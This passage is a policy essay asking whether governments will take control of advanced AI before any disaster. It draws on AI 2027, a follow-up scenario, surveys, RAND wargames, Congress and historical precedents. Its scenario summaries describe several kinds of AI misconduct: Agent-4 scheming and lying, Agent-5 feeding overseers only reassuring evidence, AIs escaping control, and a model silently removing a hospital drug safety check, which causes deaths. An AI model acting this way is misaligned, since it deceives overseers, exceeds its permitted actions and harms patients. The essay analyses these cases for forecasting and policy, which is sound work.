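In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public first hears about Agent-4. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and alignment team members. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

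The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and several government employees. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea when the company's employees protest. It then tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

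In AI 2027, the White House is already getting nervous before the newspaper story about the memo, because the speed of AI progress has repeatedly surprised it over the past year. The administration has three worries: misaligned AI (the subject of the memo), too much power in one private company, and ordinary concerns like job losses. The government also already has the practical means to act: a contract it can amend, its own people on OpenBrain's security team, and a set of emergency plans from August.

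The leak finally pushes Washington to act because it makes waiting politically risky. Before October, only the silo knew enough to object, and most of its members worked for OpenBrain. Afterwards, Congress, voters and allies want to know what the President is doing about it. The same leak in January, when AI was fifth on the list, would probably have led only to hearings and a denial.

Without the leak, the government would probably still have taken more control, but later and for another reason. Its August plan was to seize computing power if America's lead came under threat, so the next big step would most likely have come when DeepCent caught up. That step would have made OpenBrain larger without necessarily leading anyone to examine Agent-4 more closely. The leak's main effect is to bring misalignment to the attention of people with the power to stop the project.

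AI 2027 leaves unclear whether any of the officials in the silo saw the memo before the newspaper got it. If none did, the President learned from the press that his country's most important AI might be working against its makers, eight months after the government's first briefing on Agent-2. That would be a serious failure of the arrangement meant to keep him informed.

### Two endings from one vote

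The worried researchers ask the Oversight Committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee splits 6–4, and *AI 2027* has one ending for each way the vote could go.

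In the race ending, six committee members vote to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 is superb at office politics and makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. This is fairly easy, because the committee had already decided that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. When China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees. By the end of 2027 humans have probably lost their last chance to control their future, and in mid-2030 a later AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

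In this ending, the absence of a disaster is harmful because it leads people to dismiss new warnings about AI. They remember earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true. A government that acts before any catastrophe has to keep believing in a danger it has never seen, and this one stops believing within a few weeks.

In the slowdown ending, six members vote to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They catch the copies telling contradictory lies, which finally persuades OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds a series of more transparent models. By January 2028 one of them is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the slowdown sets OpenBrain back roughly three months.

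It also takes away OpenBrain's lead, which prompts the largest government intervention in either ending. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project calls this a soft nationalisation. It works because the competitors' chief executives agree to it. They accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and many of their staff join the merged project. The Oversight Committee grows to 5–10 technology executives and 5–10 officials, including the President.

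This is close to the merger that Aschenbrenner predicts, including the pretence that the companies volunteered. But in his account the government merges the labs because it has understood what superintelligence means. In AI 2027 the President has understood that for months. He acts when China is about to catch up, and only in the branch where his own side has just slowed down.

In the slowdown ending, humans survive and most live very comfortably. However, a small committee controls the AIs, and by 2030 the United States effectively runs a world government. In his summary on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander acknowledges that this kind of rule "could still fairly be described as technofeudalism". Congress never gets control of the project. When an opposition candidate demands congressional control during the 2028 campaign, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow.

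Both endings of AI 2027 start from the same memo, backlash and committee, and two members changing their votes would turn one ending into the other. AI 2027 doesn't give a breakdown of the vote, so the government's representatives might have been on either side. The awakening puts the question of Agent-4 before people who can decide it, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what they will decide.

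In the slowdown ending, the US government decides to distrust one particular model, but it is still racing China. The President's attitude to China hardly differs between the two endings. In the slowdown he also fails to reach a deal in December 2027, and two months later he chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose" over a compromise. A treaty comes only in July 2028, after the two countries' superintelligent AIs have negotiated it.

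The race ending follows the course that seemed most plausible to Kokotajlo and his co-authors. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would be most likely to keep humans in control. They think slowing down is the better choice, but thought a government in this position would probably carry on. Kokotajlo has since admitted that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to shut it down.

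### Four deaths in a hospital

Nine months after publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project published a different version of the governments' awakening on its blog. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes two main changes. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, because that looked closer to the real state of the industry at the start of 2026. Agent-4 also fights back when it is in danger of being shut down.

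Close competition pushes the companies to sell their best models early. In May and June 2027 they release agents that can do a large share of software engineering and other remote work, and unemployment jumps. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses its medication. Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the program faster. Weeks later, when the system is busy, the software dispenses extra doses and four patients in intensive care die. NeuroMorph's researchers find in the logs that the model had identified the risk of overdose but removed the check anyway, without telling anyone.

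Protests break out in several states, and NeuroMorph withdraws the model. The White House had put military and intelligence staff on the companies' security teams after an earlier Chinese theft. It now assigns more federal personnel to oversee all three companies. Congress passes a long-debated bill requiring AGI companies to give the Energy Department the weights of their most advanced models for national security tests. It also approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

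The law is the biggest difference from AI 2027, in which Congress mostly sends subpoenas and the President governs AI through a contract with one company. Here the deaths bring in the legislature, and the rules cover every leading developer before anybody has heard of Agent-4. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the President orders an investigation. Agent-4 and Elaris's best model test each other under the Energy Department's supervision, and he then has OpenBrain shut Agent-4 down. (It has already escaped by then, with China's unwitting help.)

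The deaths are only one of three triggers. AI becomes the executive branch's top priority only after American intelligence learns in November that DeepCent suddenly has a far better model. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris and sets up an Oversight Committee. The deaths lead to a law, the leak leads to the end of Agent-4 in America, and fear of China leads the state to take control. The last two triggers come directly from AI 2027.

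Four deaths are a tragedy but not a catastrophe, as the word is used here, so this is still an awakening without a disaster. It is a much less clear-cut case than the first version, because Congress acts only after people die. One reader commented that even this was far too optimistic, because the story would be in the news for a day and an AI would have to accidentally kill something like 10,000 people to cause such a shift. Veld replied on the AI Futures Project blog that the greater "wakeup" also came from job losses and from more people knowing how strong the best models were.

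That reply is reasonable, but it makes the scenario hard to use as evidence about the effect of the deaths. Veld also assumes from the start that the US government responds somewhat more competently than in AI 2027. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much the hospital contributed. I suspect a long-debated law would be the easiest part for four deaths to bring about, and a new body with real powers would be much harder.

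Veld's scenario gives some indication of how firmly the group holds to a route without a disaster. He wrote it during a research training programme, and its events are the ones he considers most likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing them and broadly agree that they are at least plausible. In his published comments, Kokotajlo found the geopolitics a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he added that similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He did not object to the deaths or their consequences.

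The group's later policy plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, doesn't explain what would lead the government to act. As Kokotajlo told Lawfare, it assumes that the government does what the group recommends.

The group seems quite confident that the White House will get involved as AI research speeds up, and that fear of China will be a large part of the reason. It is much less confident that this will happen before AI has killed anyone. In AI 2027, nobody has died by then largely because OpenBrain has a comfortable lead and keeps its most capable models secret inside the company, where they have few chances to hurt the public. If several companies were competing closely and selling their best models to hospitals, the group finds it plausible that an accident would come first.

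## What do the scenarios assume about how officials see AI, and how do officials see it?

Whether a demonstration, a theft or a leaked memo leads a government to act depends on how officials interpret it, and two officials can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Both forecasts therefore rest on a guess about how officials think.

Aschenbrenner guesses that officials will think alike. In his account, those who grasp superintelligence see it as a weapon like the atomic bomb and conclude that the state has to be in charge of it. He worries a lot that officials will be late to understand the technology, but very little that they might understand it and still disagree about what to do.

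The officials in *AI 2027* agree on much less. They see AI first as a cyberweapon, then as a race with China, then as an industry that voters dislike and a company with too much power. The President's advisers draw different conclusions from the same briefing, and even in August 2027 officials in the silo find superintelligence hard to take seriously. The AI Futures Project's explanation is that things that sounded like science fiction keep coming true, but respectable opinion shifts just fast enough to stay slightly ahead of what already exists, so the step after that always sounds absurd.

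In AI 2027, a rogue AI comes last on officials' list of concerns, and they fear it mainly as an ally of America's enemies. The AI Futures Project compares this to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, allied with rival cities and came back to destroy it with mostly native armies. The President does suspect the AIs themselves because, as a politician, he is used to people flattering him and then betraying him.

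The two forecasts also differ in where officials get their information. Aschenbrenner's officials rely on a broad consensus among scientists, executives and colleagues, which no single company controls. In *AI 2027* they rely on OpenBrain and on advisers from the technology industry. In late 2025, OpenBrain assures the government that its model will refuse to help terrorists. Officials who learn about AI from these sources could easily come to believe it is powerful but underrate its dangers.

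### What national security officials expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. The respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and senior directors from the National Security Council.

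| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Median 2032; 80% expect it by 2035 |
| When will AGI give way to superintelligence? | Median 2038; 20 people answered "never" |
| Will reliable warning signs come before AGI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical, 5% very confident |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
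| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |

Superintelligence evidently doesn't sound like science fiction to most of these people. They answered before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So at least some officials have come to believe in advanced AI without a disaster, and even without that contained incident.

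The respondents are not typical officials. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, invited 350 people through its own networks and asked them to suggest others. More than 93 per cent of those who took part had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, funded the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who think AI is important. Although the survey is decent evidence of the views of specialists a president might consult, it is poor evidence of the president's own views.

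Many respondents thought their colleagues were behind on AI. One wrote that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI", and another wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." If they are right, some government offices have noticed advanced AI, but fewer believe in it.

The respondents' fears come in roughly the order that *AI 2027* assumes. Asked for the three biggest threats from AI to US national security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries and 51 per cent automated disinformation. Security weaknesses in AI systems and humans gradually handing over decisions to AI tied for third at 39 per cent. That last worry is more common than *AI 2027* would suggest, but it is more about humans slowly giving up control than about an AI escaping. The median of 33 per cent for AI outside human control is also hard to interpret, because the phrase could cover anything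 from one stray program on a rented server to a takeover. This may partly explain why the answers vary so much.

Only 56 of the survey's 111 respondents gave usable answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they personally find acceptable. Of those 56, 61 per cent, or about 34 people, put the risk at or above their acceptable level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this finding striking in their executive summary, but the small number of answers makes it weaker than it looks. Of those asked for an acceptable level, 24 per cent said they were too uncertain to name one.

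The written answers are more useful for comparing the two scenarios. Many respondents complained that the government lacks the technical staff to check what companies tell it, and some feared that companies would exploit that gap to shape policy in their own interest. Officials in the *AI 2027* silo are in much the same position.

Several also preferred information sharing between government and industry to a "Manhattan Project", because they thought such a project would make the government even more dependent on a few firms. This is awkward for Aschenbrenner, whose friends in San Francisco mostly found The Project obvious once they had considered it. These respondents know the technology fairly well, expect AGI within years and have experience with government procurement, yet some of them considered his conclusion and rejected it. Others rejected AGI as a basis for policy altogether. One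 argued that the military can improve its capabilities without anyone deciding how likely AGI is.

### What members of Congress say

Congress is easier to study because its members talk in public. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a blogger had one AI model research every member's statements on AI and another score them. Roughly 20 of the 535 members seemed to take AGI seriously. They came from both parties, though most of those worried about a danger to humanity as a whole were Democrats. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members.

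The blogger warns that the scores are noisy, and even the figure of 20 is probably too high. One congressman was counted because he said AI would likely be among the century's most consequential technologies, which doesn't show that he had heard of AGI. Of the 21 members named, seven worried mainly or only about losing a race to China.

On the other hand, members who say nothing may believe more than they admit. Senators Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal both said that AI is no longer science fiction, so they evidently expected listeners to make that association. Senator Elissa Slotkin came closest to Aschenbrenner's imagined official when she said that AI raises some of the same fundamental questions as nuclear weapons. But her questions were about who should use the technology and under what rules, and a government project is only one possible answer.

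Concern about China often puts AGI on the agenda. In mid-2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported a level of awareness among lawmakers that would have been unthinkable months earlier. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it is known to be safe. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, was pleased with some of the questions but found that most of the talk was about winning. A committee set up to worry about China will naturally see AI as part of the contest with China, and that concern seems to have partly led it to the harder questions.

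A smaller group in Congress has been thinking about AGI in its own right. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting between experts and two Democratic representatives, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, and Lieu has a computer science degree. The participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous systems could threaten the economy, national security and global stability, even though they considered AGI a contested idea and its timing uncertain. They thought the risks would grow as systems improved, rather than appear only at a single milestone. If more officials reasoned like this, a government could act before agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

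Most lawmakers' worries are more varied. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 where one member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about pornographic images of real people. Representative John McGuire feared losing control of AI, specifically that it might stop American forces from using lethal force because the model had decided this was immoral.

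LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, described how, by September, lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals amid concern that developers were losing control of their models, following that summer's cyber incidents. Loss of control seems to have become a higher priority in Congress only after those incidents.

### The executive branch and Beijing

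Aschenbrenner's idea had one official supporter early on. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. This shows that people in Washington could reach his conclusion without a disaster. But the commission exists to study China, so it was likely to see AGI as a race. It can also only make recommendations, and has no money to build anything itself.

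Officials closer to the President have been less convinced that AGI is near. In late 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, thought it was about ten years away, according to *AI 144 Thanks for the Models*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Aschenbrenner would probably agree about speed, but he expects the same officials to take the technology away from startups. A department that wants to adopt AI quickly has good reason to leave its suppliers alone.

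*AI 2027* assumes that Chinese leaders think much like American ones. In the scenario, they too have concluded by August 2027 that a small lead in AI could mean a decisive military advantage. There is a little evidence that China's actual leaders see AI differently. The physicist Max Tegmark, discussing a private meeting between Elon Musk and Communist Party officials, said it was obvious that the officials would never let a Chinese company build superintelligence if it might overthrow them. Leaders who thought this way would put a rogue AI near the top of their list of worries, and might stop their own companies before they worried about America's.

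This evidence is second-hand, however, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI 144 Thanks for the Models* that people have often said they would never permit something and then changed their minds once the AI existed. The Chinese military's ambitions for AI seem more ordinary. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of its procurement documents that found sustained interest in using AI to detect American ships and space assets. A military can want this without expecting superintelligence, so neither piece of evidence supports the sudden change of mind that *AI 2027* gives the General Secretary in mid-2026.

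### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

Surveys and speeches show what officials believe. To try to find out what they would do, RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", over two months from spring 2025.

Each run lasts two hours. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The story is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present.

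At the start of the game, a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players have to advise the president before anyone knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it. The agents, whose goals are unknown, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

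| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 seats went to people with government experience, and 11 of those were in the last run. Some were very senior, including former deputy secretaries. But Smith and colleagues mostly report the four runs together, so it is hard to tell whether the officials behaved differently from the analysts.

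In every run, the players' advice depended mainly on who they thought was behind the attack. If they thought it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they thought it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they thought it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not do all of this at once, since a country can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive options.

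They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating possibly compromised data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug and a way to work out a rogue AI's motives and communicate with it. Many pointed out that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need the AI labs' help even to understand the attacker.

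RAND's players immediately asked about China and expected to depend on the companies, which fits *AI 2027*. But they saw a rogue AI as a reason to cooperate with a foreign adversary, while the intelligence agencies in *AI 2027* fear that such an AI would side with one. The difference may come from the quality of the evidence. RAND tells its players outright that AI agents are responsible, whereas the officials in *AI 2027* get a disputed memo about a model that still seems to be doing its job.

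The exercises provide very little evidence about whether officials would act before a crisis, because every scenario in the series contains an acute one. In "Robot Insurgency", 26 people are already dead when the discussion starts. RAND's researchers chose this format because they think the government's AGI policy is more likely to develop through crises and incidents than to be made mainly in advance. They may well be right, but this is an assumption of the exercises, not a result. To test it, RAND could brief the same players on something like Agent-2, with no attack or theft, and see whether they recommend any action beyond further briefings.

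### How the White House received *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was itself a small test of whether a forecast can get officials' attention. According to AXRP's interview with Lifland, it was written as a story because people are more likely to finish a story than an abstract argument, and because a story makes the danger feel more real to them. It drew attention quickly. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast on 15 May 2025, six weeks after publication, in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*. In Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), published six days later, the vice president appeared to refer to *AI 2027* while discussing the AI race with China, according to the Irish Examiner.

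Asked whether the United States could pause AI, Vance said he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The essay *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* takes this as proof that the scenario failed, because the White House's leading figure on AI came away from it thinking about the arms race.

That seems too harsh. Washington had been talking about beating China for years before *AI 2027*, and Vance could simply have said no if he wanted to dismiss a pause. Still, his answer is very close to what the fictional President decides in the race ending. Vance took the risk seriously enough to discuss it, but China was still the reason not to stop. We can't tell from one interview how much of this came from *AI 2027*, but Vance is a good example of an official who has noticed the danger without changing his priorities.

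In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that his median for AGI was now around 2030. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longstanding critic of the scenario, reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was furious and felt deceived. Marcus argued that national policy had been built around a date with no sound analysis behind it. Others demanded a new title or even a retraction. More constructively, Krishnan also asked that Patel have Kokotajlo and Alexander back on his podcast to explain what had changed.

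Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved by about two years, from 2028 to 2030. The AI Futures Project's record of his past forecasts lists a median of 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, but since November 2020 his median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. That is fairly steady for an AGI forecast. Krishnan's anger makes more sense if he took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction. *AI 144 Thanks for the Models* reports that at publication Kokotajlo gave powerful AI a roughly 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, and that his colleagues gave somewhat lower figures.

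A forecaster who gave an event a 40 per cent chance should lose much less trust when it doesn't happen than one who firmly predicted it. Suppose an official thinks Kokotajlo and a sceptic are equally likely to be right about AI, and the sceptic gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 2 per cent chance. If 2027 ends without AGI, an outcome to which Kokotajlo gave 60 per cent and the sceptic 98 per cent, the official's confidence in Kokotajlo should fall from 50 per cent to about 38. But if the official misremembers Kokotajlo as 95 per cent sure of AGI by then, the same reasoning would take it down to about 5. The sceptic's figure and the starting point are invented, but with any similar numbers, most of the lost trust would still come from misremembering the forecast.

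Dated forecasts probably win attention and then lose some credibility, at least when the date is in the title. It is less clear that *AI 2027* lost much. Krishnan's estimate of ten years suggests that he had never been fully persuaded, and the account of his anger comes from a critic who was delighted by the delay. Mowshowitz thought the demand for a retraction absurd, but he did want the current median displayed more prominently, and the AI Futures Project later added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword. The addition helps careful readers, but busy officials are more likely to remember the title.

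The forecasters could have avoided the dispute by not naming a year, but then the vice president might never have heard of them. The greater danger is that officials notice when a forecast date moves later but miss it when the date moves earlier again. Marcus wrote in November 2025 that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term. In 2026, Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts earlier again.

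## Can a jump in capability move a government by itself?

A jump in technology can push a government to act without hurting anyone. Within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States created a space agency and a military research agency and passed a major education law. But Sputnik was a rival's achievement, anyone could understand it, and Americans already had plans for a response. New AI models rarely meet all three conditions, and in *AI 2027* the public doesn't see the most important models.

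### What theories of agenda-setting predict

Agenda-setting is political scientists' term for how some problems get a government's attention while others don't. The best-known account comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy and published his theory in 1984. He described three mostly separate streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and shifts in public mood. Policy can change when the three meet in a "policy window", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a crisis can open a window, but so can "policy entrepreneurs", who promote a proposal and look for a chance to get it adopted.

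Kingdon counted a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience as focusing events, as Birkland (2019) explains in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. A focusing event therefore doesn't have to hurt anyone. A new AI model could be a symbol, or a personal experience for a president who tries it. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, a harmless machine that came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine. But he thought symbols mostly reinforce a worry that people already have.

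Thomas Birkland's own definition of a potential focusing event is stricter. The event must be rare and harmful, affect a particular community, and become known to the public and to policymakers at the same time. A harmless jump in AI capability doesn't meet the harm condition, and if it is also secret, it doesn't meet the publicity condition either. However, Birkland mainly studies disasters such as hurricanes and oil spills, so his work doesn't show that harmless events have no effect. It does show that even a disaster can change nothing, though it can also break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend. Nobody can tell how much an event mattered until its effects appear.

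Birkland also describes how people who want change present an event as proof that existing policy failed. That case is easy to make after a flood but much harder after an American company releases an astonishing model, because a president can just as well call the model proof that American policy is working.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who look at longer periods, found that small communities of specialists handle most issues out of public view, so policy barely changes for years and then changes suddenly. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) call such a community a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. A monopoly depends on a favourable public image and on outsiders staying apathetic. Civilian nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with progress and expertise, and started to lose it when opponents talked about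 danger and environmental damage.

Once an issue moves beyond the specialists, Congress and the president take it up, and they can deal with only a few big issues at a time. Baumgartner and colleagues think an issue can be pushed to that level by "a mighty blow" or by minor events that add up, like grains of sand that finally cause a landslide. Federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings had all risen together. The researchers could not say which of the three was the main cause. If AI policy changes in the same way, a fairly modest new model might set off a large response, but only because of the events before it.

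### Sputnik

The American response to Sputnik was quick:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik |
| 3 November 1957 | Sputnik II carries a dog into orbit |
| 6 December 1957 | The launch of Vanguard, an American satellite, fails |
| 31 January 1958 | The United States launches its first satellite, Explorer I |
| 7 February 1958 | The Defense Department sets up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) |
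| 2 April 1958 | President Eisenhower asks Congress for a civilian space agency |
| 29 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the law that creates NASA |
| 2 September 1958 | He signs the National Defense Education Act |
| 1 October 1958 | NASA opens, three days short of a year after Sputnik |

On the four-step scale, the government got as far as mobilising resources, and no one had died. But Sputnik supports Aschenbrenner less strongly than it first appears to, because officials already knew most of what it showed. The Eisenhower Library's *Early history and development national aeronautics and space* notes that the Soviet Union had announced plans to launch a satellite. In August 1957 the Soviet Union had also announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile. The missile was far more dangerous to Americans than a radio transmitter in orbit, but it drew a much smaller reaction.

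The administration was fairly calm about the satellite itself. Eisenhower wanted to fly spy satellites over other countries, and no country had protested when Sputnik flew over it. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, told him that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", according to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*. The public was much more alarmed. Congress began hearings in November, and NASA's *65 Years Ago* describes how a Republican president and a Democratic Congress then agreed on the new agency. So Sputnik is mainly a case of a frightened public pushing a government that already had the facts. Aschenbrenner instead expects officials themselves to be persuaded by what they see.

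The response was also quick because much of it already existed. Eisenhower had approved a scientific satellite before Sputnik flew. NASA absorbed an aeronautics agency founded in 1915. Supporters of federal money for education had been losing in Congress for years, and Sputnik gave them a new argument. Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk and a clear example of what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, suggested putting the word "defense" in the title of their bill.

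Even so, the Moon programme, the most expensive part of the American response, required a second Soviet success more than three years after Sputnik. President Kennedy proposed the programme in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union sent the first person into space.

### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none in Wuzhen, China. That July China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", and many others have repeated the phrase.

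Some direct evidence supports the link. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the *New York Times* in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on the country's politicians. But this is only their account, and researchers who want funding have good reason to make such a claim.

The dates suggest a smaller role for AlphaGo. The State Council had already listed AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before the match in Seoul. Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after the match. Ke Jie's defeat came about six weeks before the date on the 2017 plan, too late to explain much of a document that many ministries had to agree on. The Obama administration had published an AI research strategy in October 2016, which may have worried the Chinese government at least as much as AlphaGo's wins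 did.

AlphaGo probably made China's plan more ambitious and perhaps quicker, but it did not start Chinese AI policy. Birkland describes this kind of effect, in which an event speeds up an existing trend. The plan was mostly about industry, and is little evidence that China's leaders expected superintelligence.

### ChatGPT and the wave of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much better model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Neither had caused a disaster, yet in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee, and in July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on the training and safety testing of very large models. That week Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries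 and the European Union signed a declaration about the risks.

This is the clearest evidence that a jump in AI can move Western governments by itself, and Aschenbrenner extends the precedent into the future. It helped that officials could try the product themselves. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and heard AI clone people's voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, which gave him more to worry about. Kingdon, though, included policymakers' personal experiences among his focusing events.

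The response was weak, however. The companies could drop their commitments, the summit's declaration was not binding, and Congress passed no general law on AI. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. One election can therefore undo an awakening, at least when it depends on an executive order.

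Baumgartner and colleagues argue that some responses last longer because a burst of attention can leave behind new institutions, such as NASA, that carry on after the public has lost interest. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, survived a change of government the following year, though it is now called the AI Security Institute. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021, so when ChatGPT appeared, legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to an existing bill. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing.

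ChatGPT did not move politicians everywhere. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found that academics were leading the debate in opinion pieces in major Swedish newspapers, while politicians were relatively quiet. The findings are preliminary, and a minister can work on AI without writing about it in a newspaper. But the same product was available in Stockholm and Washington, so the difference in how politicians responded must come from something other than what the model could do.

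### Why it matters who made the jump

The strongest responses followed achievements that were public and easy to grasp. Sputnik passed overhead, AlphaGo beat a champion, and ChatGPT held a conversation. Proposals were also already available, including satellite projects, education bills and a draft European law. Sputnik and AlphaGo, unlike ChatGPT, were foreign achievements for the governments that responded.

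That probably explains much of the difference between 1958 and 2023. A foreign success makes a government look as if it has fallen behind, and the obvious remedy is to spend money on catching up, which pleases scientists, generals and local employers. After a domestic success, officials have the much less popular job of restraining a company that is winning. If this is right, a jump in AI capability is most likely to move a government when it happens in another country.

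This supports the part of *AI 2027* in which China mobilises first, but it weakens the idea that Washington will mobilise because of what American companies build. A Chinese jump would be more like Sputnik for Americans, and many of them made that comparison when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. But a government alarmed by a rival will mostly want to speed up its own AI development.

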